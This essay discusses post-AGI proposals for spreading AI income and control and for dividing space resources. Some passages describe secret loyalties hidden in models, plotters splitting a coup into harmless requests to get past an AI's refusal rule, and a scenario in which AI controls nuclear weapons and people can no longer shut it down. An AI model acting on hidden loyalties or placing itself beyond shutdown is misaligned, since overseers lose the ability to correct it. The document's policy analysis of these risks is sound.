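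**Separate worlds for rich and poor.** In this scenario, the owners move to one exclusive world, and people living on a basic income settle on others. Alexander imagines that by the year 10,000 the average person will never have met anyone with a different level of wealth. Envy would fade, and an objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses, might no longer apply. Kolodny thinks the central wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Subordination can arise only between people who have a real relationship, so an owner whom nobody meets or hears from subordinates no one. Domination doesn't require such a relationship, so an unseen owner who could switch off a colony's power supply would still dominate the people living there.

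People could leave the poorer worlds if they owned ships and had somewhere to go. They would be most secure if they also owned their star and the machines that collected its energy, and no outsider could seize either. An income sent from the owners' world would be much less secure, because the owners could stop paying. If the two worlds were 50 light years apart, people would wait 100 years for a reply to a complaint.

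## Proposals to spread control of AI and its income

An income that someone else can stop gives people little protection, whether it comes from another star or from the national government. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) therefore compares plans for sharing AI's output by how much control citizens would have over the machines that produce it.

Charity gives citizens no control. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the machines only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares, so it can vote at company meetings and still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens directly. The most extreme option Trammell and Ho imagine is giving each citizen some actual equipment, with a "kill switch"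 that can shut it down or destroy it.

A basic income might survive even after people's work lost its value. Today, if one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, a legal system funded by the others' taxes makes him pay, and each of them knows the same would happen to him if he cheated. This enforcement could continue without workers, but it would then depend on a bargain among the rich, which a shock or a renegotiation could end.

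### Promises by AI companies

OpenAI originally capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment, which was meant to prevent a few investors from receiving nearly all the income from AGI. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

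If every investor had been subject to the 100-fold cap, which is a simplification, the nonprofit would have received nothing until the company had returned 100 times the money invested. Its 26 per cent stake under the new structure pays from the first dollar and is worth more to it until returns reach about 135 times the investment. At 10,000 times, the nonprofit would get 99 per cent under the cap and 26 per cent under the new structure. It may receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the difference. The restructuring therefore helps the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but probably costs it most of the money in the extreme case that the cap was designed for.

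The cap also failed as a commitment, because OpenAI could negotiate its removal before any investor had reached it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had some power over the terms because they supervise charities and companies in their states. Without that kind of outside authority, a company's leaders can abandon a promise when they no longer want to keep it.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2020, would turn such a promise into a contract. An AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Signing would cost little while such profits seemed unlikely. Suppose, for example, that the clause took 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits reached 20 per cent of world output would give away 6.8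 per cent of world output and keep 13.2 per cent.

That would be more than enough to make everyone comfortable, but the company would still own all its machines. It could also report smaller profits by spending more on research, or refuse to pay once no court could force it to. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause has mostly gone unused. Valenti, who says he is not an economist, would combine it with a fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use, starting immediately at a few dollars per megawatt-hour. At $3, data centres drawing 100 gigawatts all year would pay about $2.6 billion, or roughly $8 for each American. The fee would mainly serve to set up the collection and payment system before the large profits arrived.

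### Shares for everyone

Public shareholding addresses ownership more directly. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page plan that proposed a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, to give every American a stake in the growth from AI. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that the plan would also shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains. OpenAI later reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake in the company (Benzinga, *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $150 per American, and the company would have to grow several hundredfold for each person's share to become a substantial fortune.

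A government fund that depends on AI profits could make the government resemble the oil states that Drago and Laine warn about. As a shareholder, the government would lose money if it restrained the AI companies, and whoever captured the government would also control the fund. Giving shares to citizens avoids some of this risk, but many people might sell them early. Trammell and Ho point out that such sales could also harm others by concentrating control of the economy. This is a reason to restrict sales even by people who understand what they are giving up.

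*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), favours broader ownership of assets. It describes how the 401(k), an American retirement account, gave many workers investments other than their homes. But people fund these accounts from their wages. After AGI, someone else would have to put the first money in, perhaps from a wealth tax, which could in principle also stop shares of wealth from becoming fixed.

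In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Open Global Investment, under which private companies would develop AGI and people anywhere could buy shares in them. The host country's government could still regulate the companies. The plan would require fewer new laws than a world fund, and it would give foreigners a reason to want the leading company to succeed. However, people without savings would get nothing, and shareholders might have almost no votes, as at SpaceX. The host government could also seize foreigners' shares once the shares became valuable enough.

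The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Ho admit that it might sound cartoonish and that using it carelessly on critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. It would also be less effective if robots can rebuild quickly. In an economy that doubles every year, destroying half of all machines sets production back by only one year. The switch would work better against something slow to replace, such as chip factories, but the owners would have a strong incentive to build new ones without switches.

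### The citizen's dividend

In *AI 2040*, government fees on computing power and robots fund the citizen's dividend. The United States and China jointly limit how much AI can grow, companies buy permits, and the American government distributes most of the fees to every adult citizen. Hamamoto (2026), who checked the scenario's text in October, gives the amounts in *What Is AI 2040?* as $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. *Introducing Plan A* gives different figures, perhaps because Alexander worked from an earlier draft. All of these figures come from a story in which the plan succeeds.

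Alexander says the payment is pegged to computing power because most other prices fall so drastically, but the peg also protects people's relative position. A payment fixed at $45,000 would shrink by more than 98 per cent relative to total output in ten years if the economy grew by 50 per cent a year. Even a growing payment might not buy everything, because land becomes more expensive in the scenario while goods and mental work become cheap.

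People outside the United States receive much less, on average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. An American's payment is about 38 times as large in 2032 and 111 times as large in 2035. The scenario describes this gap as a concession to political reality and does not present it as fair. China receives no payments because it has its own AI boom.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer a strong reason to give everyone a share of the income from AI. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI is exposed to the risk that superintelligence destroys humanity. If she bears part of the risk without consenting to it, fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit. They also argue from self-interest, since nobody knows who will develop superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of an enormous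 fortune. They extend this argument to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could provide every person with $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger. A footnote in *AI 2040*, quoted by a reader below the AI Futures Project's announcement, appears to put growth during the 2030s at about 200-fold. After that much growth, the same payment would cost less than 2 per cent of world output. The obstacle is that no government has to pay foreigners. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* observes that most current proposals are for national measures such as tax reform and regional trials of basic income.

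The American dividend could fail in several ways. It depends on a treaty with China, and the scenario puts the chance that anything like its plan happens at between 3 and 15 per cent. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how much automated research would achieve and how quickly AI would spread. In the scenario, the employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038, so citizens would lose their ability to strike just as they came to depend on the payment.

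The timing of payments matters as much as their size. Anthropic has proposed starting capital accounts and wage insurance now, but saving new kinds of tax and payments resembling a basic income for a time of unprecedented unemployment. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, compares his own plan to fire insurance. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that the plan would fund direct payments, training and independent oversight of AI. Waiting for high unemployment avoids paying for a disaster that may never come, but by then the people who need the payments may have less power to demand them. It would be safer to pass the law and build the tax system early, even if the large payments started later.

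If a country acting alone taxed only the profits of AI companies, the companies could move elsewhere. A tax on each use of an AI model by customers in the country would be harder to avoid, because the customers would stay.

### Rules on whom AI obeys

None of these payments would stop a small group from using obedient AI to take over the government that makes them. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill therefore recommends that AI be required to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This rule challenges the premise that automated armies and ministries would always obey. A human soldier can refuse to fire on a parliament, and the rule would require a robot soldier to refuse too.

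A developer could write the rule into the document that describes how its AI should behave, train the AI to follow it, and test whether the AI helps with fictional coups. MacAskill adds that security must restrict even senior executives, because anyone who could secretly retrain the AI could remove the rule.

Some companies already publish such documents. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above those of ordinary users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and some specialised models may follow different rules, though the ban would matter most in a system built for the military.

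When a developer publishes a document setting out how its model should behave, outsiders can compare the model's conduct with what was promised. James Tillman's checklist for such documents, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, includes accountability and common knowledge. Common knowledge could be especially valuable for a ban on helping coups. An official who knew that the army's AI would refuse an illegal order would have less reason to attempt a coup, and other officials would have less reason to join him out of fear.

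The rule would be hard to enforce in some cases, even with an honest attempt. A plotter could divide the work into harmless pieces, asking one copy of the AI for a list of disloyal officers, another for a transport schedule and a third for a plan to restore the television service. Two people might both claim to be the lawful president. Plotters who controlled parliament could legalize the coup in advance. The AI would need some idea of legitimate government beyond current law, which would also give it more power to overrule people.

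*AI 2040* goes furthest in this direction. It has AI take control of things such as nuclear missiles around 2040, once the AI is judged to be fully aligned, while politicians continue to make policy. If a president ordered a launch as part of a coup, the AI would refuse. Eventually people could no longer shut the whole system down. This would be a strong defence against a human dictator, but it would leave no remedy if the AI turned out not to be fully aligned.

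### Dividing control among suppliers, branches and countries

Other safeguards don't depend so heavily on one AI's judgement. If several companies supply the military, a secret loyalty in one company's AI does not give a plotter the whole army. Suppose, for illustration, that he has an independent 20 per cent chance of corrupting each supplier. Adding two more suppliers to the first cuts his chance of success from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent if he needs all three, but raises it to 49 per cent if any one is enough. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if no single supplier's systems can overpower the rest. It also gives little protection against a head of state who can openly command all of them.

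Oversight by more than one branch of government is meant to keep the executive from controlling military AI alone. A legislature or court might have to approve changes to the AI's chain of command, and legislators would need AI advisers that the executive did not control. This oversight could still fail if one party held every branch, if the executive kept the relevant systems secret, or if the AI acted before a court could meet.

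An international project would go further by preventing any one country from controlling the best AI. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up to build the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join, because they were not accepting American terms forever.

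*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also recommends that the powers of any major new institution for superintelligence expire unless its members renew them. MacAskill suggests that the deadline could depend on how much computing the AI had done rather than on the date, which makes sense if AI can fit centuries of research into a few years. An institution that already commanded the strongest AI might ignore the deadline, so its members would need their own way to enforce it.

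Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have some bargaining power now because they control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and new factories are slow to build. They could use it to demand votes in an American AI project or a share of its income, but they would have to do so before the project could make all its own chips.

### AI for each individual

Most of these safeguards are meant to make powerful institutions act responsibly. Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have their own powerful AI, so that people remain useful and can defend their interests.

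At first, people would use AI tools that made them more productive. A small manufacturer might train a model on its own methods and keep the data from the large AI companies. Later, when AI could do nearly everything, each person would have agents that followed their owner's detailed wishes and used the owner's judgement and local knowledge. The agents would earn money for their owner, and the state would tax that income. This proposal challenges the premises that ordinary people have nothing to sell and that a few companies control all the AI.

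Drago and Laine think even a temporary period of joint work would help, because more people could acquire capital and political experience before their labour lost its value. They contrast this with Russia's sudden economic reforms in the 1990s, when a few oligarchs quickly gained control of valuable resources and allied with President Yeltsin. Putin later used the same concentrated wealth to secure his own power and eventually freed himself from the oligarchs' influence. The example supports a slow transition and also shows how private oligarchy can turn into dictatorship.

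The proposal is weakest once human judgement adds little. If one person can afford a single agent and another can afford a million, making agents loyal to their users preserves the gap between them. Drago and Laine accept that human augmentation won't last forever and that it could raise inequality, because the most talented people may gain most from the tools. They also worry that AI could be priced at a level that a company can pay to replace an employee but an individual cannot afford. Free public access to computing power would help, though the government would then decide how much each person got.

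They would also ban AI from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards. This would stop AI from becoming richer than its human owners by saving more than they do. Assadi argues instead for letting AIs own property, because they would then have a reason to defend everyone's property. Assadi's policy becomes more attractive than the ban if people cannot keep control of AI. Even if people do keep control, the ban would not stop a very small number of them from owning everything.

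### One project or many

Wide access makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI but easier for somebody to cause a catastrophe with it. Keeping AI in a single, closely guarded project reverses those risks. For example, suppose one project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance of falling under the control of a small group. If ten separate projects each have the same 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40 per cent, even if no group could control them all. If better defences cut the chance for each project to 0.5 per cent, the total falls to about 5 per cent, and ten projects become much safer than one.

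This is why Drago and Laine put defences before wide access. They want governments to pay for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and rewriting insecure software. They expect a large AI disaster to make voters accept central control, and they fear that the authority would never give it up. They compare this to Lenin's followers promising that the state would wither away after the revolution, when the concentrated power went to Stalin instead.

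Supporters of central control can answer that some dangers may have no adequate defence, or that defences may arrive too late. If a widely available system could make a weapon capable of killing everyone, almost any access would be too dangerous. Drago and Laine reply that wide access to AI would also help the rest of the world resist a rogue system, unless that system improved itself extremely quickly. The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself and whether defence can keep up with attack, and neither is known.

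Central control might also come about for purely political reasons. The reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects presidential candidates to make ever more drastic promises about AI until one proposes taking over the companies. The American government already has legal tools for this, including the Defense Production Act. In Plan B, which *AI 2040* rejects, the United States merges the leading companies' staff, computers and algorithms into one project under the president. *AI 2040* warns that this could add the danger of concentrated power to all the existing dangers of a race.

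Under their preferred plan, governments would limit the total amount of computing power, but almost all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. Open research would make it hard to build a secret loyalty into a model. To discourage cheating, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other could seize or destroy the offender's computers without attacking its cities.

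This would probably make a takeover by one company much harder. But it would give two governments joint control over the world's AI supply, while other countries joined as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimates that attempting the plan from 2029 would have a 72 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover and a 42 per cent chance of producing a great future. For a race, his estimates are 25 and 10 per cent. He has little confidence in the exact figures, but they imply that even his favoured plan could prevent an AI takeover and still go wrong in another way, such as rule by a small group.

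MacAskill would accept a single leading country only if several companies or institutions within it shared power and it had strong protections against a takeover. Otherwise he prefers a coalition of democracies or a fully global project. These conditions are sensible but hard to establish quickly, because a government that believed it was racing for survival would be reluctant to share control.

### The rules in force in October 2026

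The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. These could make it harder for one executive to misuse a company's AI. But the accord does not spread ownership, and it gives Congress and the courts no role, because it is voluntary and Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it.

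Binding AI laws mostly concern safety and disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, which might help an employee who discovered a secret loyalty in a model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws limits how much of the world's AI one person may own or control.

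## Proposals to divide the resources of space

No law sets out how to divide the resources of space. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory there, but it leaves open who gets the energy and matter of the solar system, let alone of other galaxies. The choice of rule would matter long before anyone reached another star, because people who know the rule will start trying to benefit from it. This is one reason to design a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth early, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends.

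### What each rule would reward

If space goes to whoever arrives first, the owner of the first self-replicating machines gains the most. The discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes the point that a country that has fallen behind on Earth might also win by building solar collectors early. The rule rewards speed even when it is wasteful, since neither of two rivals gets ahead if both use extra energy to go faster. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99 per cent. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster probe reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years sooner.

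In the worst case, which Forethought calls "burning the cosmic commons", competitors use up whole stars to launch more and faster probes. Forethought is unsure how much energy anyone could waste this way, and it also worries that such a race would favour people who only want to acquire more resources.

An auction removes the reason to rush to claim resources first. It favours people who are rich at the time of the sale, so it rewards making money beforehand by any means. Its effects also depend heavily on who receives the payments. If everyone gets an equal share, people who buy nothing at least receive something for the galaxies they give up.

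Dividing space resources equally among everyone alive at a deadline would favour poor people and countries with large populations. Nobody would need to get rich before the deadline to secure a share, but parents would have a reason to have children before it, and dishonest officials to register people who do not exist. The deadline would also exclude everyone born later, who could make up nearly all the people who ever live.

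Wide ownership might also lead to better use of resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that the more people share power, the more they can gain by jointly funding things they all value. Suppose each owner gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending a unit of resources on herself, and 0.01 from every unit that anyone spends on preserving Earth's wildlife. If 20 owners each contribute a unit, each gains 0.2 and gives up 1, so they will not agree. With 1,000 owners, each gains 10 and still gives up 1. They would still need a tax or a contract to stop people from benefiting without contributing, so Forethought warns against dividing government into too many independent pieces.

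Equal shares per country would suit the way governments negotiate treaties but would produce strange results. Each of the 193 members of the United Nations would get about 100 million of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would have 10,000 galaxies per person, while India would have one for every 14 people. Any country could double its share by splitting in two. The claims would also belong to governments, so a dictator could keep his country's galaxies for himself.

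The table compares the approximate shares that four countries or their citizens would get. The last row assumes that people bid in proportion to their current wealth.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 4% | 17% | 18% | 0.0001% |
| Equal shares per country | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Auction | 35% | 20% | 4% | Almost nothing |

The United States would lose heavily by accepting either of the first two rules, and it is probably the country best able to refuse. The usual proposal in response is to divide space by bargaining power, so that nobody can do better by fighting. Suppose two powers could go to war over space, the stronger would win 70 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. The stronger power can expect 56 per cent of the original value from fighting (0.7 × 0.8) and the weaker 24 per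 cent. Both should prefer any deal that gives the stronger between 56 and 76 per cent. An equal split would give the stronger power a reason to attack, unless it cared more about avoiding war than about gaining more galaxies.

If people expect bargaining power to settle how space resources are divided, they will spend the period of fastest AI progress manoeuvring for position instead of cooperating to reduce the danger. *AI 2040* itself raises this problem, according to a July 2026 critique of the scenario. An agreement reached before anyone knows who will lead would avoid some of this manoeuvring.

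Governments could also leave space as a commons that nobody owns. Without rules on use, resources would go to whoever reached them first. An authority could instead lease out asteroids or sunlight for limited periods and share the rent among everyone, but people would then compete to influence the authority. The deadlock at the International Seabed Authority shows how hard it is to agree on terms, though later generations could change the terms when leases expire.

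### The epilogue of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* combines several of these rules. It discusses space in an epilogue and a separate Space Governance Supplement. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the authors left this material out of the main text because they feared Washington policymakers would find it weird to read about auctions of galaxies.

In the epilogue, delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty for space. A critic describes a system that distributes claims widely and lets people sell them freely. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates each person's initial share at about one ten-billionth of everything reachable, or roughly two galaxies. Some people trade their claims for assets on Earth, and by the critic's account, much of space ends up with those who were already rich before AGI. The epilogue openly accepts this outcome, in which the people who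 own less still live far better than anyone does today. Its authors believe that massive redistribution of wealth is politically impossible.

The supplement suggests a waiting period before people may sell their claims, although it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. The delay would give people time to learn what their claims were worth, but they could still sell once it ended. It would also need to apply to private agreements to sell later, or buyers could sign people up on the first day.

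Another plan in the epilogue reserves 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically, to give people a reason to be good before the division. The critic doubts that this would work, because people who fear being stuck at the bottom forever would save money instead of hoping for a prize, and could easily learn to fake whatever the judges look for.

The fewer people qualify, the more tempting it would be to cheat. If a million altruists shared two billion galaxies and the rest of humanity shared the other 18 billion equally, each altruist would have 2,000 galaxies and everyone else about two and a quarter. People would fight over every decision about who had been good. If 800 million people qualified, each would get only two and a half galaxies on top of an ordinary share. People would then have less reason to cheat, but also less reason to do anything difficult to qualify.

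The supplement also suggests staged allocation, which would distribute 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The first few delays would lose almost nothing, since waiting 1,000 years puts only about one five-millionth of the reachable universe out of range. But if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the tenth round would come after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies would be unreachable. Someone would have to send probes to the remaining galaxies well before deciding who owned them.

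Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply on every claim, whoever owned it. The supplement says a superintelligence might be needed to work out exactly what these bans cover, because they depend on unsolved questions such as which experiences are bad for the being that has them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the delegates would not have the same AI work out what an ideal civilisation looks like before negotiating. An author replied that using AI to solve such problems is basically the right approach, and that the epilogue describes specific arrangements to show what the results might look like.

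Other readers disagreed about how much the rights would achieve. One thought it unwise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose beliefs would rule, and that mutual tolerance had worked better than most ways of ending religious wars. He also expected settlers' beliefs to change within a few centuries. But believers could instruct their AI to keep them faithful forever, and children born in such a colony would have little chance to question its beliefs. The plan's defender suggested that it might enforce a right to leave, though the scenario does not specify one.

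### What a galaxy would cost

If space resources could be sold freely, the concentration of ownership would depend on their price. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has estimated that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. He calls this a weakly held guess.

Kwa gets the upper figure of about $25,000 per galaxy by dividing the world's total assets, about $500 trillion in early 2026, among 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. This is a reasonable upper limit for a cash auction, because bidders cannot together pay more than they have. Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest gives $13,000. The average person's share of world wealth is about $60,000, which would buy two or three galaxies even at the higher price.

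The dollar amounts represent shares of world wealth, so they apply only to a saver whose investments grow as fast as everyone else's. Kwa acknowledges that the rich or AIs might earn higher returns, in which case very few people could buy even one galaxy. Commenters raised other doubts, including that existing companies might not matter if a small factory can build almost anything.

Kwa sets the lower figure, 1 per cent of world assets or $250 per galaxy, on political grounds. Kwa thinks that if the galaxies sold for less, whoever was in power perhaps 1,000 years later would declare the sale manifestly unfair. They could then cancel it or shoot down the owners' probes. A sale below that price is possible but unlikely to last. Fear of cancellation could even push the price lower. A buyer who thinks a galaxy is worth $1,000 but sees a 90 per cent chance of losing it will offer only $100, and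 the low price will make the sale look still more unfair.

Most buyers would pay more for a nearby galaxy than for a distant one, because nothing could ever return to Earth from the most distant reachable galaxies. Light can make a round trip only to galaxies within half the maximum reachable distance. That region has an eighth of the volume, so only about one reachable galaxy in eight could ever send back a message or a shipment. People who want to trade or stay in touch would compete for those and ignore the rest. Others might not mind the distance, such as altruists who want as many happy lives as possible wherever they are. On Kwa's figures, a millionth of the reachable universe would cost between $5 million and $500 million. One altruist who did a similar calculation still thought some charities offered a hundred times as much good for the money.

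One reader doubted that the rich could buy up most claims, arguing that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority of people to sell. He is probably right if galaxies sell for $25,000 each, since half of them would cost $250 trillion, half of everything people own. At $250 each, half would cost $2.5 trillion, a modest part of what the world's billionaires already have, and each seller would receive about $625 for two and a half galaxies. The danger of concentrated ownership is therefore greatest if most people don't care about distant galaxies and will accept almost any offer.

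### Russia's vouchers

The critic compares this system to Russia's privatisation of state companies in the early 1990s. From October 1992, the government gave nearly every citizen, about 148 million people, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for company shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Inflation had just destroyed most people's savings, and many sold their vouchers for the equivalent of $5 to $20. At $20 each, all the vouchers would have cost about $3 billion.

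Workers and managers could also buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms. When the voucher programme ended in 1994, they held roughly two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised firm. Many workers then sold to their managers, sometimes because they feared losing their jobs. In 1995 the government gave banks control of large stakes in oil and metal companies as security for loans that it never repaid. In one deal, companies linked to the banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky paid $159 million for 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos, whose market value exceeded $20 billion by 2003. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that by then 22 business groups controlled about 40 per cent of Russian industry.

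People still dispute why ownership became so concentrated. The critic blames free sale, which let poor people sell valuable claims before they understood them. Defenders of the programme reply that the most famous fortunes came from the 1995 deals, in which buyers used cash and political connections rather than vouchers. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova put much of the blame on weak legal protection for small shareholders. Managers could sell a company's products cheaply to firms they owned, or issue new shares to their friends, so even a worker who kept their shares could end up with almost nothing.

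All three explanations are probably partly right, and they suggest different lessons for space. Desperate selling should be less common in *AI 2040*, where Americans receive millions of dollars a year and can ask a superintelligence what a galaxy is worth. Foreigners with much smaller payments might be more willing to sell. Bad management is a more general danger, because few owners could check on a claim millions of light years away. One commenter on Kwa's estimate expects wealth that nobody watches closely to pass from its nominal owners to the people who manage it, which a ban on sales would not prevent.

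### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is nevertheless to make space claims inalienable. Everyone would receive a share, and nobody could sell it, pledge it for a loan or lease it for 1,000 years. The ban would cover the resources that determine how long a person can live. Because it would take nothing from the rich, the critic hopes it could win support even if redistribution did not. Similar bans already exist in law. Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits, most countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery.

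If people cannot transfer their shares, they lose trades that would benefit both sides. A woman who cares only about life on Earth might want to swap a remote galaxy for a house by the sea, and the buyer might have good plans for the galaxy. A critic could reply that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, if only by mining it and sending the output home, but nothing sent from about seven-eighths of galaxies could ever reach us. Their owners could still settle them or choose what happened there, but an owner who wanted to do neither would have a useless share that she could not give up.

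Disguised sales are harder to deal with. An owner might keep her title but sign a contract giving a company all the energy from her stars as a "management fee". Limiting the length of contracts would help, because an owner who can change managers every ten years keeps some control, but she needs other managers to choose from. If only three companies had probes, each could demand 95 per cent of the output, leaving her with a title worth very little.

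A cap on each owner's total holdings would permit most trades and still limit concentration. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* discusses a cap of anywhere from one star system to a million as a way to stop anyone from having enough energy to cause a galaxy-scale catastrophe. With a limit of ten galaxies each, 20 billion galaxies would need at least two billion owners. But several owners could combine their resources and act as one. A rich buyer could also put claims in the names of friends or employees, so the authority would have to find out who really controlled each one.

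Lawmakers could combine the two ideas by making only a small part of each person's share inalienable. If everyone had two and a half galaxies and could sell all but 1 per cent, each person would still keep about 2.5 billion stars. This would prevent people from selling everything while blocking very few useful trades.

However, nearby resources would matter more than the percentage. An inalienable share of the Sun might give its owner power on Earth, which an inalienable galaxy would not. Divided among eight billion people, the Sun's output is about 5 × 10^16 watts each, more than 2,000 times as much as all of humanity uses now. A small group could not dominate the solar system if it had to rent most of its energy from everyone else on short contracts that people could really refuse to renew. Inalienable shares of sunlight would therefore address the technofeudal scenario more directly than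 any rule about other galaxies.

### Rounds for later generations

The critic's second remedy is to allocate space resources in rounds instead of all at once when AGI arrives. The critic suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now, then letting a future competition or civic process decide who gets the next 1,000 light years, and so on outwards. The first round could reflect existing wealth if politics requires it, but most resources would remain unclaimed. People born after AGI could take part in later rounds and correct a bad rule before the next one.

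The first round would cover around ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, which is plenty. But dividing the rest by distance would be awkward, because it would take more than ten million rounds in all, including more than 2,000 almost empty ones between the edge of the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy. Rounds containing equal amounts of matter would make more sense.

A more serious weakness is that the winners of the first round might control all the later ones. If a few people own every star within 1,000 light years, they have nearly all the energy, machines and weapons in existence at that point, and they could ignore a process that gave the next stars to somebody else. They could also use their resources to make themselves more intelligent and win any competition fairly. The critic recognises this second problem and suggests adjusting later contests to compensate. Staged allocation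 is much safer if the first round is the most equal one, but the critic is prepared to accept a first round that is less equal than later ones.

Later rounds would also give people a reason to copy themselves. If each person gets an equal share and someone creates eight billion obedient copies of himself, he and his copies will collect half of the next round. He could start without new technology, since some rich men already have unusually large families through surrogacy. The critic proposes counting all copies of a person as one and treating any attempt to force other children into obedience as a violation of the universal rights.

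That would stop the crudest abuses, but it is hard to say how long copies should count as one person. Two copies who have lived apart for 500 years may have different friends, beliefs and plans, so giving each of them half a share would be unfair. But if copies count as separate people after 500 years, a patient owner can make copies early and wait for the extra shares. Persuasion is another problem, because a parent could raise thousands of children to support him willingly.

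Giving everyone an equal share of space resources would reward whoever created the most people. Governments could remove that reward by giving each family line a fixed share, however many members it had, but this would be unfair to people in larger lines. If one person had a single descendant and another had 1,000, the only descendant would receive 1,000 times as much as each of the others.

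## Proposals to delay settlement and enforce agreements in space

Governments can correct a rule for dividing space only until someone acts on it. A probe already on its way to another galaxy would not turn back if lawmakers changed the rule. MacAskill and others therefore want to postpone the biggest decisions. Other writers have tried to work out how anyone could enforce an agreement after settlers have left.

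### The case for waiting

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher, imagines that England signed a treaty in 1700 giving up Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were trading away. A treaty from the first years of AGI could look just as bad three centuries later. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* adds a moral reason to delay settlement. Almost every past society made serious moral errors, such as owning slaves, and settlers could spread our errors throughout the universe with no way to undo them.

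In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that governments could ban the use of certain types or amounts of space resources, require approval from several countries first, or promote a norm against grabbing them. He thinks even a small clause in a new space law could matter, such as one that bars anyone from leaving the solar system without international agreement or allows only verified scientific missions to leave. Few officials would object, since they think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years, but for the same reason they do not discuss it seriously. Negotiators at the UN talks on space resources could include such a clause, though it would probably not be binding.

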